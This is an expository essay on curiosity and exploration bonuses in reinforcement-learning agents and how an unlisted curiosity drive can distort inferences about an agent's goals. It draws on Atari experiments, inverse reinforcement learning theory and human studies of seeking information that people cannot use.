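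In Q*bert and many other Atari games, the policies at the two extremes ended up behaving much alike, even though one of them was meant to pursue the bonus. They behaved very differently in Pitfall! and Beam Rider. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploratory policy scored better, because high scores require a long series of actions that bring no immediate reward.

The zero-weight policy differs from an agent that has never had a bonus. It scored about 8,400 on Pitfall!, where the same basic learning algorithm without a bonus scored slightly below zero, so it must have benefited from what the exploratory policies learned. It also plans further ahead than the most exploratory policy, because the researchers made that policy discount later rewards more heavily. An experimenter who compared the two would need to check that a difference in information-seeking didn't come from this difference in planning.

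Morere and Ramos keep two separate estimates for each action. Q is the task reward it is expected to bring in the long run, and U is the expected bonus. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

score = Q + κ × U

Setting κ to zero stops exploration immediately, without any retraining. Suppose every look through the hatch earns a bonus of 1 and κ is 2. Without a watering can, looking lowers Q by 1.2, but the bonus adds 2 to the score, so the agent looks. If the experimenter sets κ to zero, the agent stops looking. With the can, looking raises Q by 0.2, so the agent looks at either setting. The experimenter can therefore tell which looks depend on the bonus.

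Chen and colleagues instead limit what the bonus can do. Their method maximizes the total of task reward and bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as possible. Because nobody knows this maximum in advance, the algorithm also trains a second policy on the task reward alone, for comparison. It gives the task reward more weight when the curious policy does worse on the task than the second policy, and less weight when it does better.

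They tested this on 61 Atari games. An agent with an ordinary random network distillation bonus beat an agent without one with an estimated probability of 0.49, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. With the constraint, the probability rose to 0.65. The constrained agent also beat one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59.

An experimenter could freeze both policies and compare what they look at, but the result would depend on whether looking lowers the task reward. The constraint rules out useless looks that lower it. If opening the hatch didn't, a policy that opened it every morning would do just as well on the task and earn more bonus. The curious policy could therefore have an exploration drive that appears only when looking doesn't lower the task reward.

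Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, can also be arranged so that it never changes which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how in 1999. The developer assigns a number Φ to each state, and the agent receives

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 2 when the hatch is open and 0 when it is closed. The agent earns 2 for opening the hatch and loses 2 when it closes again. If every day starts and ends with the hatch closed, the extra rewards add up to zero whatever the agent does, so they can't make a useless look worthwhile. An ordinary curiosity bonus has no such repayment. Even with repayment, an agent might keep a habit of opening hatches if training stopped before it had found the best policy.

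### Exploration without a bonus

An agent can also learn to explore when its developers reward only the task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a network to produce intrinsic rewards for a series of new agents, each starting from random weights. They adjusted the network to increase the task reward that an agent collected over its lifetime of many episodes, and they did not build in a reward for novelty.

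In the "Empty Rooms" environment, each agent searched for an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new locations until it found the goal, and then to return there without exploring further. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with a count-based bonus, which kept encouraging exploration after they had found the goal.

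A second environment shows more clearly how this differs from a general attraction to the unknown. It contained three objects whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C and then return to the better one, but it discouraged them from visiting B. B's value was as uncertain as C's, but B could never be the best choice, so learning its value was useless.

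In these experiments, the curiosity was in the learned reward function, while each agent's policy started from scratch and had to keep learning. When the researchers gave the reward network only the current step instead of the agent's history, it did much worse. They also trained a policy with its own memory to maximise task reward over a whole lifetime, and it did better than agents trained with the learned reward. Such a policy can adapt to a new task through its memory, without needing a bonus or new weights.

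In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested when this happens. They trained a language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and it always chose the action with the highest estimate. One task was to choose between three slot machines with unknown odds, and the other was to cross a small grid with holes to reach a goal. The odds or the grid stayed the same for a block of 30 episodes on average, then changed. The table shows the reward on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play by an agent that knows the environment.

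| Condition | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Long blocks, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New environment every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No value placed on later episodes | About the same | 0.41 |

With long blocks, the model did better on the slot machines than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.61. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each machine from the agent's current beliefs and picks the highest, so it sometimes tries machines it is unsure about. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model does something similar by accident, because its estimates vary almost at random with the details of the record when it has little evidence. This might explain why it still explored the slot machines when training placed no value on later episodes, though they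 acknowledge that they have no theory to support this explanation.

The researchers conclude that exploration vanishes without memory or a recurring environment, but they measured it mainly through reward. An agent that forgets everything can't use what it finds, and nothing is worth remembering if the environment changes every episode. Reward would therefore fall in both cases, even if the agent explored as much as before. They also filled the model's memory with random play before each test, which did some of the exploring for it.

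The agents' movements on one grid give more direct evidence. Over ten trials, they spent about 9% of their steps in holes during the first three episodes, but only 0.2% from the eighth episode on. They also began to reach the goal. The network learned from experience even though its weights stayed the same. Some agents found the goal by chance and stopped searching, while others never found it.

Training an agent to keep plants alive could produce the same pattern. Suppose developers train an agent on many plants, each with its own unknown risk of dry soil, and reward it only for live plants and low costs. Inspecting each new plant a few times would increase its reward by showing how often the plant needs water. The frozen agent might then inspect every new plant a couple of times and stop, like the agent whose bonus restarted every Monday. It might also inspect a plant it can't water, if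 training never included one.

Knowing the training reward isn't enough to tell whether an agent has an exploration drive. An agent trained with an exploration bonus may have no such drive once the bonus fades, while one trained on task reward alone may investigate everything unfamiliar.

### Can a network with fixed weights be curious?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents are not curious and only explore at random, however varied their behaviour. A deployed language model is a fixed function that maps its context, the text it is given, to probabilities for the next piece of text. Raising the randomness, generating several answers or retrieving documents changes the function's input or how the system samples from its output, but not the function itself.

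They reserve the word "curious" for systems that do four things. The system must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and its predictions must improve because of what it observes. It must also choose actions partly for the improvement it expects from them, and keep what it learns after the original observations have left its context. For open-ended curiosity, they also require the system to choose for itself what to investigate.

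They illustrate the difference with two versions of an agent studying a new material, of which only the second counts as curious. The first generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its context. The second predicts what each experiment would show under competing hypotheses, runs the one that would best distinguish them, and uses the result to choose the next.

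One could reply that a model can learn within its context window, where its predictions often become more accurate as observations accumulate, much as if it were updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy their first two conditions. But they argue that better predictions don't by themselves make an agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost once the observations leave the context.

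Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, take up the question of choosing actions in order to learn. They use a frozen model that predicts observations from its context. To judge what an observation taught the model, they compare its later predictions with that observation in the context and with it masked:

reward = sum over later observations of [log probability with the observation − log probability without it]

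A separate policy is then trained to earn this reward, so that it will explore unfamiliar environments well. The model provides a measure of learning without any change to its weights.

Their proofs also show that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions matches information gain in every environment. One problem is that an observation can improve the next prediction without adding any information about the environment's rules. If dry soil usually stays dry overnight, checking the soil today helps to predict its state tomorrow, even when the model has already learned this pattern. The method can work when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of independent experiments. Their reward then approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer.

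Fixed weights don't rule out curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a system that meets their four conditions for curiosity by revising a set of written hypotheses while its language model's weights stay fixed. When the relevant calculations might be hidden inside a network, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the network lacks it.

Their definition is also stricter than it needs to be for someone inferring an agent's goals. An agent that forgets everything at the end of each episode would fail their condition about keeping what it learns. But if it gave something up to open every hatch it met in every episode, that behavior could still mislead anyone who inferred its goals from it.

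They propose a behavioural test for the condition about acting to learn. When two actions are similarly useful for the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal. A frozen policy usually receives no intrinsic signal, so only the first half of the test applies unless developers have built in a switch like the bonus weight in *Never Give Up*.

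### The missing experiment

The most direct way to find out how a bonus affects an agent after training would be to train otherwise identical agents with and without one, freeze them, and compare how much reward each gives up for useless information. No published study appears to have done this.

Pathak and colleagues came close to testing this when they ran their frozen Mario agent on new levels, but they had no matching agent trained without curiosity, and they measured how far the agent got rather than what it would give up to see something. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared policies with and without weight on the bonus, but those policies shared a network, and the researchers compared their game scores. Chen and colleagues also trained their two policies together, with shared layers for processing images. The bonus could affect both policies in such a pair, so it might leave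 a drive behind even if the two showed no difference.

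## How does an overlooked curiosity drive distort the inferred goal?

Someone studying a trained agent can rarely rule out an exploration drive but can easily forget to consider one. An observer who lists gems, doughnut shops and live plants as possible goals may not think to add exploring for its own sake.

### One look through the hatch

Suppose an observer sees the plant-tending agent open the hatch on its first morning, giving up 1.2, and sees nothing else that it does. The observer assumes that the agent is noisily rational. With only two options, to look or not to look, the Boltzmann rule becomes

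P(look) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × net gain))

where the net gain is what the look brings the agent minus the 1.2. With β = 2, three possible explanations predict the look as follows.

| Explanation | What the look brings | Net gain | Probability of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the plant and saving water | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Seeks novelty, with a bonus of 2 for a first look | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
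| Is indifferent to both | 0 | −1.20 | 0.08 |

If the observer considers only caring and indifference, and thinks them equally likely beforehand, then

P(cares | look) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.08) = 0.88

If the observer adds novelty-seeking and gives all three the same prior probability, then

P(cares | look) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.83 + 0.08) = 0.40

Novelty-seeking gets 0.55 and indifference the remaining 0.05. In both calculations, caring is about seven times as likely as indifference. The observer with the shorter list was right to treat the look as strong evidence against indifference, but wrong to give caring all the probability that indifference lost.

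The result doesn't depend much on the size of the bonus. The observer assigns caring a probability of 0.55 with a bonus of 1 and 0.36 with an enormous bonus. The prior matters more. If the observer gives novelty-seeking only a 10% chance beforehand and splits the rest equally, the probability of caring is 0.69. An observer who knows whether the developers trained the agent with a bonus can choose this prior more sensibly, although an agent can also learn to explore without one.

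### Why more looks may not correct the error

Whether more data removes the error depends on the drive the observer left out.

An agent might care nothing for the plant but earn 2 for each bit it learns about today's soil. Opening the hatch then brings it a net gain of 0.56 every morning, so it looks about three mornings in four, and its interest never fades. For the observer who considers only caring and indifference, each look multiplies the odds in favour of caring by 7.2, and each morning without a look multiplies them by 0.44. If the agent looks on six of the first eight mornings, those odds reach about 27,000 to 1. More data has made the observer nearly certain of something false, because Bayes' rule favours whichever listed explanation best predicts the behaviour, even when all of them are wrong.

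An observer could also check how well the winning explanation predicts the behaviour. Over eight mornings, this check would reveal no problem, since an agent that cared about the plant would look at least six times in about 31% of cases. Over a hundred mornings, the agent would look about 75 times, while the caring explanation predicts 60. A gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one run in a thousand. But observers seldom know β, and an observer who raised it from 2 to 5.6 would find that the caring explanation predicts 75 looks too, and would conclude that the agent cares about the plant and makes fewer mistakes than expected.

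Adding the missing drive removes the false certainty, but the observer still learns slowly. An observer who starts out thinking caring and this kind of curiosity equally likely will put curiosity at only 60% after the same eight mornings, and will typically need about 55 mornings to reach 95%. If the agent earned 1.59 per bit instead of 2, each look would bring it 1.4, exactly what a look is worth to the agent that cares, and watching the hatch could never distinguish the two. Watching the can would help, because an agent that is only curious has no reason to water. But an agent that developers had rewarded for both live plants and information would water too.

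### Rewards that depend on the past

A bonus that fades creates a different difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of inverse planning that tries to recover an agent's whole reward function from its policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a reward function as a number for each combination of current state, action and next state. If "state" means the state of the world, a count bonus doesn't fit this definition. Opening the hatch on moist soil earns 2 the first time and 0.2 the hundredth time, although the hatch, the soil and the plant are the same.

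An observer can still fit a fixed reward to such an agent, but the result will be misleading. Take the curious agent that opens the hatch on the first two mornings and then stops. After ten mornings, the observer looks for a fixed reward r for looking that makes the probability of a look 0.2:

2 × (r − 1.2) = ln(0.2 / 0.8), so r = 0.51

The agent has lost interest in this hatch, but it would open an unfamiliar one at once if the bonus counted looks through each hatch separately. The observer instead concludes that the agent mildly likes an open hatch, and expects the agent to look about one morning in five from now on.

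One remedy is to widen the definition of a state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a state can include the agent's whole history. The number of earlier looks is then part of the state, so the bonus is an ordinary reward again. But no complete history occurs twice, so the observer sees only one choice in each state. To learn anything, the observer must guess which feature of the past matters to the agent, and someone who has not thought of curiosity is unlikely to guess the number of earlier looks.

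In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards of this kind as a reward machine, a set of nodes with rules for moving between them as events occur, where the reward depends on the current node. They had to define a new space of possible rewards and add the history to the behaviour that their method learns from. A machine with three nodes could represent an agent that enjoys only its first two looks, but a bonus of 2/√N would need a new node for every look.

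Allowing for history also gives the observer more explanations to choose from. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that different reward machines can produce exactly the same behaviour. It calls the one with the fewest nodes minimal, but the agent's actual reward may not be the minimal one.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even an observer with a complete list would face some ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem of recovering rewards ill-posed, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. How much this matters depends on how the observer wants to use the inferred reward.

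Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions remain possible under three common assumptions about how an agent chooses, including the Boltzmann rule. They show that the ambiguity is harmless if the inferred reward is used only in the environment where the observer watched the agent, but that nobody can guarantee the inferred reward will work in a new environment. In the plant example, a fixed reward of 1.4 for looking predicts the same visits to the hatch as concern for the plant and for saving water. If someone takes the watering can away, the agent with those concerns will look with probability 0.08, while the agent with the fixed reward will still look with probability 0.60.

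Wrong assumptions can do more damage than ambiguity. Skalse and Abate find that the standard methods tolerate some mistakes, but that a slight error about how the environment works or how much the agent discounts later rewards can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their theorems cover agents whose choices depend only on the current state, so the theorems apply to a count bonus only if the state includes the count.

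Watching the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across the environments, the inferred reward will carry over to a new environment, even if the observer has not fully identified the reward. This holds only if the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions.

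Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who doesn't know this. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which takes the reward function and produces a policy. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. An agent that opens the hatch and waters dry soil might want a live plant and plan well. It might also want a dead plant but always plan the opposite of what would achieve that, or it might want nothing and follow a rule.

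Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the planner ignores its reward and always produces the observed policy. In another, the agent is rewarded for whatever it does. Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives an equally simple explanation with the opposite goal.

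Behaviour and a preference for simple explanations therefore can't prove that an agent cares about a plant, however much behaviour is observed. Care may still be more or less likely than curiosity, and experiments may still help. An observer who assumes that the agent mostly does what serves its goal rules out the perverse planner, and can then learn from an agent that gives something up to look when looking can't help the plant. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want.

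Part of their argument also depends on people being complicated. They claim that any reasonable account of a human must describe many biases, which makes it much longer than the absurd alternatives. A small trained agent may have a shorter true description, and its developers have its code and training rewards as well as its behaviour. But the absurd explanations are just as short for such an agent, so its developers still need assumptions about how it plans.

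### Testing curiosity as an explanation for human choices

If an observer considers several kinds of curiosity, an agent's choices can sometimes show which kind fits best. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, with people whose rewards the researchers knew. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking on one of three disks below each picture. Three of the pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants had to reach a goal five times, with any of the three counting, and they started near the beginning of the network each time.

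Six pictures formed a path to the goals, and wrong turns led to two trap pictures from which participants had to start the path again. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random region of 50 pictures with no goals. There, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 pictures at random. The region worked much like a television with a remote control, since participants could always click for another picture they couldn't predict.

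The researchers arranged the network so that everyone would almost certainly reach the same goal every time, and they randomly set its value at 2, 3 or 4 francs for each participant. After finding it once, people with the 2-franc goal had good reason to search for something better, while those with the 4-franc goal knew that nothing better existed. The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57, of whom 21 had the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

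During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more of their time in the random region. On later searches, those whose goal was worth less took longer to return to it and spent more of their time in the region. The 2-franc group showed no sign of losing interest over the four later searches. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, although it could not earn them any money.

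Poor memory doesn't easily explain these visits. After the experiment, the participants drew a map of how the pictures were connected. At least 75% of them correctly drew each link from the traps to the end of the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. So most people knew much of the way to the goal and could have gone there more directly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models to people's choices to find out what attracted them to the region. Each model estimated how much money an action would eventually bring, and three also estimated how much intrinsic reward it would bring.

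| Model | Intrinsic reward for reaching a picture |
|---|---|
| Novelty | −log of how often the person has seen this picture, as a share of all pictures seen |
| Surprise | −log of the picture's probability, given the previous picture and the disk chosen |
| Information gain | How much the visit changes the model's estimates of where the disks lead |
| No bonus | None; the model explores because it starts with high hopes of finding money |

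Interest in the region could last partly because novelty here depends on a picture's share of all visits, whereas a bonus of 2/√N fades with every visit. If someone spreads their visits evenly over the 50 random pictures, each picture accounts for at most a fiftieth of the total, so its novelty stays at or above log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, however long the person keeps clicking. Information gain, by contrast, fades as the person learns that the region is random.

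The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and measured how well it predicted the choices of the rest. Testing on the remaining participants matters because the models with a bonus had 27 adjustable parameters and the one without had 19, and a more flexible model can always fit old data more closely. Novelty was the best explanation for most participants, with information gain second, and novelty also came first in each of the three groups. The novelty model predicted over 40% of choices on the first search and over 60% on the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

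They also tested whether their method could identify the right model. They used each of the four models to simulate 60 participants, then ran the same comparison on the simulated choices. It always identified the model that had produced them. This model-recovery check shows that the experiment can tell the four models apart, but not that any of them describes how people really choose. A model comparison has the same weakness as the observer at the hatch, because it can only find the best of the models it includes.

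Modirshanechi and colleagues guarded against this by simulating participants with the fitted models and comparing the simulated behaviour with the real behaviour on 43 summary measures. The novelty model came closest overall. Even so, they describe their models as tools for summarising data and say they can't confidently claim that the novelty model reflects how people think. They also doubt that the result necessarily extends to situations where people seek information with no reward in view.

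Some features of the design also call for caution. The researchers used models in which each group could weigh money and curiosity differently, so the link between hope of a better reward and exploration was partly built into the models. Participants gave up only time and effort, and the researchers acknowledge that charging for time or actions could change how much people explore. They also excluded four people who took more than three times as long as their group's average on the later searches, because they took this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so the analysis may have left out some of the people most drawn to the random region.

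The model without a curiosity bonus can explain visits to the random region only by random choices or by an unrealistic hope of finding money there. An observer who relied on it might conclude that people in the 4-franc group didn't understand the rewards, when they may have understood them and wanted to see more pictures. Leaving out a drive can therefore distort what an observer thinks an agent believes as well as what it wants.

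### Which drive, and in which environment?

An earlier experiment shows how easily novelty-seeking can be mistaken for knowledge of where the goal is. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) gave 12 people a smaller network with ten pictures, a goal and no random region. Participants had no hint of where the goal was, yet their first search took 118 actions on average, compared with about 10,000 for random clicking. Wrong turns kept sending them back to the traps, so the traps became familiar while the pictures nearest the goal remained the most novel. Anyone who sought novelty was therefore drawn toward the goal before seeing it. Novelty explained participants' choices better than surprise or uncertainty did.

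In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) list other human studies in which surprise, information gain, the rate of progress or empowerment best explained behaviour. They suggest that the best explanation may depend on the experiment, because different ways of exploring work best in different environments. In their simulations of six intrinsic rewards, information gain was usually best for discovering an environment and learning its rules, while novelty was best for visiting every part of it equally often. A combination of the two came close to the best result on every measure. The four models of human choices each had at most one intrinsic reward, so comparing them couldn't test this combination.

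An observer who adds a single "curiosity" hypothesis may therefore still choose the wrong kind of curiosity. Gruaz and colleagues' program can help by generating environments in which agents with different drives behave as differently as possible. Experimenters can then choose an environment that helps tell the drives apart before they collect any data.

Researchers also use inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and some of their methods could represent a drive that fades. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) infers rewards that change over time and applies this method to mice in a maze. If a mouse lost interest in unfamiliar corners, the inferred reward for visiting them could fall. The fall wouldn't show whether the mouse had become bored, tired or hungry, or whether a new corner would revive its interest. *Fitting Reinforcement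 Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes methods that explain an animal's behaviour by several hidden intentions. These could separate exploring from working toward a goal, but a researcher would still have to work out what each intention was.

### How well people recognise a search for information

People seem to consider curiosity as a possible motive from an early age. In *Intuiting Informavores*, Varga (2024) tested what infants expect of others by measuring how long they looked at different events, since infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. Infants of 14 months looked longer when a person sought information about an object's location despite already knowing it than when the person was uncertain. In another experiment, infants expected a person to explore a new object rather than a familiar one. Infants therefore appear to expect people to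 look for information both because it is useful and because something is new.

Recognising exactly what someone is trying to learn is harder. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, showed 110 adults sixteen 45-second recordings of people moving balls around on a touchscreen. Each player had been trying to find out either which of two balls was heavier or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. The observers said which property the player was testing.

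Viewers correctly identified what the player was testing 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised tests of attraction and repulsion 67.2% of the time, but tests of weight only 53.4% of the time. They also found a search for information harder to recognise when the player's actions had produced little evidence. They were right about 66.4% of the most informative clips and 54.3% of the least informative.

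The task was also easier than the one facing an observer at the hatch. Droop and Bramley had told the observers that every player was trying to learn one of two things, so the observers didn't have to judge whether a player wanted to learn something or to bring about some result. Droop and Bramley acknowledge that this let people answer by elimination, and several did, with explanations such as "They didn't do the force test so I knew it was mass." Many observers also took collisions between the balls as a sign that the player was testing weight. By that reasoning, a player who just enjoyed crashing balls into each other would have seemed to be testing weight too.

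## What do choices about useless information show?

An observer who can't tell care from curiosity by watching an agent can change its situation to create a probe, a test in which rival explanations predict different choices. The simplest probe lets the agent make the same observation but prevents it from using what it learns. An agent with only a world-state goal should then stop giving things up to look, while one that seeks novelty or information gain should continue.

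### Taking away the watering can

Suppose the observer has seen the agent open the hatch once, and now puts the probability that the agent cares about the plant at 0.40. The observer removes the watering can, locks the old hatch and offers the agent a second hatch, which it has never opened, on the other side of the plant. Opening this one also subtracts 1.2.

An agent that cares about the plant gains nothing by looking, because it can no longer help. For a novelty-seeker that keeps a separate count for each hatch, the first look is still worth 2. The table uses the same noisily rational rule as the earlier calculation.

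| Explanation | Chance of opening the new hatch | Probability before the test | If the agent declines | If the agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the plant and saving water | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Seeks novelty | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Is indifferent to both | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

One choice about useless information therefore shifts the probabilities a lot in either direction. But a refusal is evidence only against novelty-seeking. Caring and indifferent agents are equally likely to refuse, so caring remains about seven times as likely as indifference, a ratio that comes entirely from the earlier look. If the agent declines another unfamiliar hatch, the probability that it cares rises to 0.84. More refusals can't raise it above 0.88, the probability that an observer who had never considered novelty would have calculated from the first look.

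To learn more, the observer could offer to sell the agent a can on a day when both hatches are locked. An agent that cares about the plant expects 8 with a can and 7 without one, so it should be willing to pay 0.5. It would accept with probability 0.73, and the other two kinds of agent would accept with probability 0.27. If an agent that declined one useless look then buys the can, the probability that it cares about the plant rises from 0.72 to 0.87.

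Interpreting the choice requires knowing what the agent gives up to look. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. An agent that cares only about the plant therefore has no reason to refuse a free look, even if it is useless, and in this model it would take such a useless look half the time.

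The agent must also have good reason to believe the new hatch is useless. If it thinks there might be a watering can behind the hatch, it may open it for the plant's sake. For a single day, finding a can and seeing the soil would raise the expected result from 7 to 9.4, so the agent would need to think a can at least 50% likely before giving up 1.2 to open the hatch. If it could keep the can for a hundred days, a 1% chance would be enough. So the observer should first let the agent open plenty of other hatches and find nothing but soil.

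### Other ways to make a look useless

Removing the can changes the agent's surroundings, which may confuse it. The observer could instead leave the can in place and offer a look at the soil in the evening, after the agent has decided whether to water. This keeps the morning as it was in training. But the test requires that the agent already know how often the soil is dry, because otherwise an evening look could help it on later days. The agent might also want to look to check whether it made the right decision.

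The observer can avoid the second problem by offering a look at an outcome that is already fixed and that the agent never influenced. For example, the observer could offer a sealed card that records whether the plant survived on a day when the agent had no can. That plant is gone, and the agent can't change the result.

The observer can also raise the penalty for looking until the agent declines about half the time, which shows how much a look is worth to it. An agent that cares about the plant and saving water would accept a penalty of up to 1.4 with the can and none without it. A novelty-seeker would accept up to 2 for its first look through a new hatch, with or without the can. An agent with both motives would accept up to 3.4 with the can and 2 without it. The 1.4 difference is the look's value for tending the plant, and the remaining 2 is curiosity. The observer needs a new hatch for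 each penalty level, because the novelty bonus falls after every look.

If the agent can understand an auction, the observer can measure this value more directly. In *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023) asked people to bid between 0 and 5 cents to learn how much they had won on a coin flip. A computer drew a hidden price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the hidden price and saw the result, while the others saw question marks. People do best by bidding what the information is worth to them, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing the result at an acceptable price.

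### What people give up for news they cannot use

Psychologists developed these tests from experiments with animals. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave 40 people a series of lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. Before each result, participants chose which of two sets of five cards to watch as the cards turned over, one every three seconds. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss. The colours in the other set were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won. The researchers told participants that the lottery results were already fixed.

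Participants chose the informative set on 43.95% of all trials, a quarter of which offered the information for free. They gave up 2.87% of their available winnings, while someone who always chose the informative set would have given up about 11%. People chose it less often as the price rose, but some still did at 5 cents.

Some of the costly choices could have been mistakes. To check this, Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people value information only for its use with one in which they also dislike remaining uncertain. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, and it still did better overall when the researchers left out the free trials. People's interest in the informative set also stayed about the same over seven blocks of trials, so they probably weren't just learning how the cards worked. They also weren't checking an earlier decision, because they had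 made none that could affect the lottery.

These results don't show whether people were drawn to information or wanted to escape uncertainty. Bennett and colleagues point out that their model predicts the same choices under either motive. The same ambiguity would arise with an artificial agent, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a look shows concern for the plant.

People will also make a physical effort to get information they can't use. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021) showed 26 adults some of the nine cards that would decide a lottery. Participants could see the rest early by squeezing a hand grip at one of six levels of force, or do the lightest squeeze and wait. They chose the information less often when it took more force, and more often when the result was uncertain or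 they were likely to win.

*When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would accept pain to get information. Forty participants watched coin flips where each side was worth a different number of points, without knowing which side was worth more. They could find out by accepting heat on the forearm, but they received their winnings either way, and refusing didn't shorten the wait. The researchers had adjusted the heat for each participant to produce low, moderate or high pain, at average temperatures of 38.3°C, 42.0°C and 45.8°C. Participants accepted even high pain in nearly half of trials, and were more willing to accept pain when the amounts were larger or further apart.

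In all of these experiments, the researchers told people what they would give up for the information. An artificial agent usually has to learn this from experience, as participants had to in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* by Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024). They chose between "Find Out Now", which immediately revealed whether they would win points after a 20-second wait, and "Keep It Secret". Both options won half the time, but a win averaged 80 points with the first and 120 with the second.

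A second group chose between two shapes that had the same payoffs as the first group's but gave no advance information. This group showed how often people would choose the worse option simply because they had not yet learned that it paid less. The odds of choosing the worse option were higher when it gave advance information: 1.76 times as high in the first experiment, with 99 people, and 1.46 times as high in the second, with 253. Participants' estimates of what each option paid showed no consistent sign that advance information had made them overestimate the worse one.

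### Avoiding information

People sometimes prefer not to know. Goh and colleagues cite research in which people avoided medical results that might be bad, or avoided checking their investments when the market was falling. Avoiding medical information is common enough that Offer, Oglanova and colleagues systematically reviewed research on it in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (2025). In *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024), 85.3% of men who were risk-averse about gains said they would not want to know whether they were the biological father of a child, compared with 76.6% of risk-seeking men. These were survey answers, so they don't show what the men would do if offered a test.

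An agent that refuses to look at useless information may still have a preference about the information itself. The observer can test this by requiring the agent to give something up to keep the hatch shut. An agent that cares only about the plant would give up nothing to open the hatch or to keep it shut. By Good's theorem, an agent that gives something up to avoid free information must care about something besides the plant, unless the information would change how others treat the agent.

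A preference for good news can also look like curiosity. Without a can, the plant survives with probability 0.7. If the observer makes dry soil more common, so that the plant survives with probability 0.3, the result is just as uncertain as before, at 0.88 bits. An agent that seeks information should be equally willing to look in both cases, while one that wants good news should be more willing when the plant will probably survive.

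### Why the human results don't carry over to artificial agents

These experiments show that people will give something up for information they know they can't use, but they don't show how common this is in artificial agents. People may seek such information because uncertainty makes them anxious or because they enjoy looking forward to a win, and we have no reason to assume that a trained network has either motive. Its choices depend on its training, so two networks with the same design could choose differently if only one received a curiosity bonus.

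Bennett and colleagues suggest that valuing information for its own sake may save people the work of calculating how useful it is. Levine makes a similar suggestion about active inference. Only a test on a trained agent could show whether it had learned the same shortcut, and the 44% from the lottery experiment would be a poor predictor of the result.

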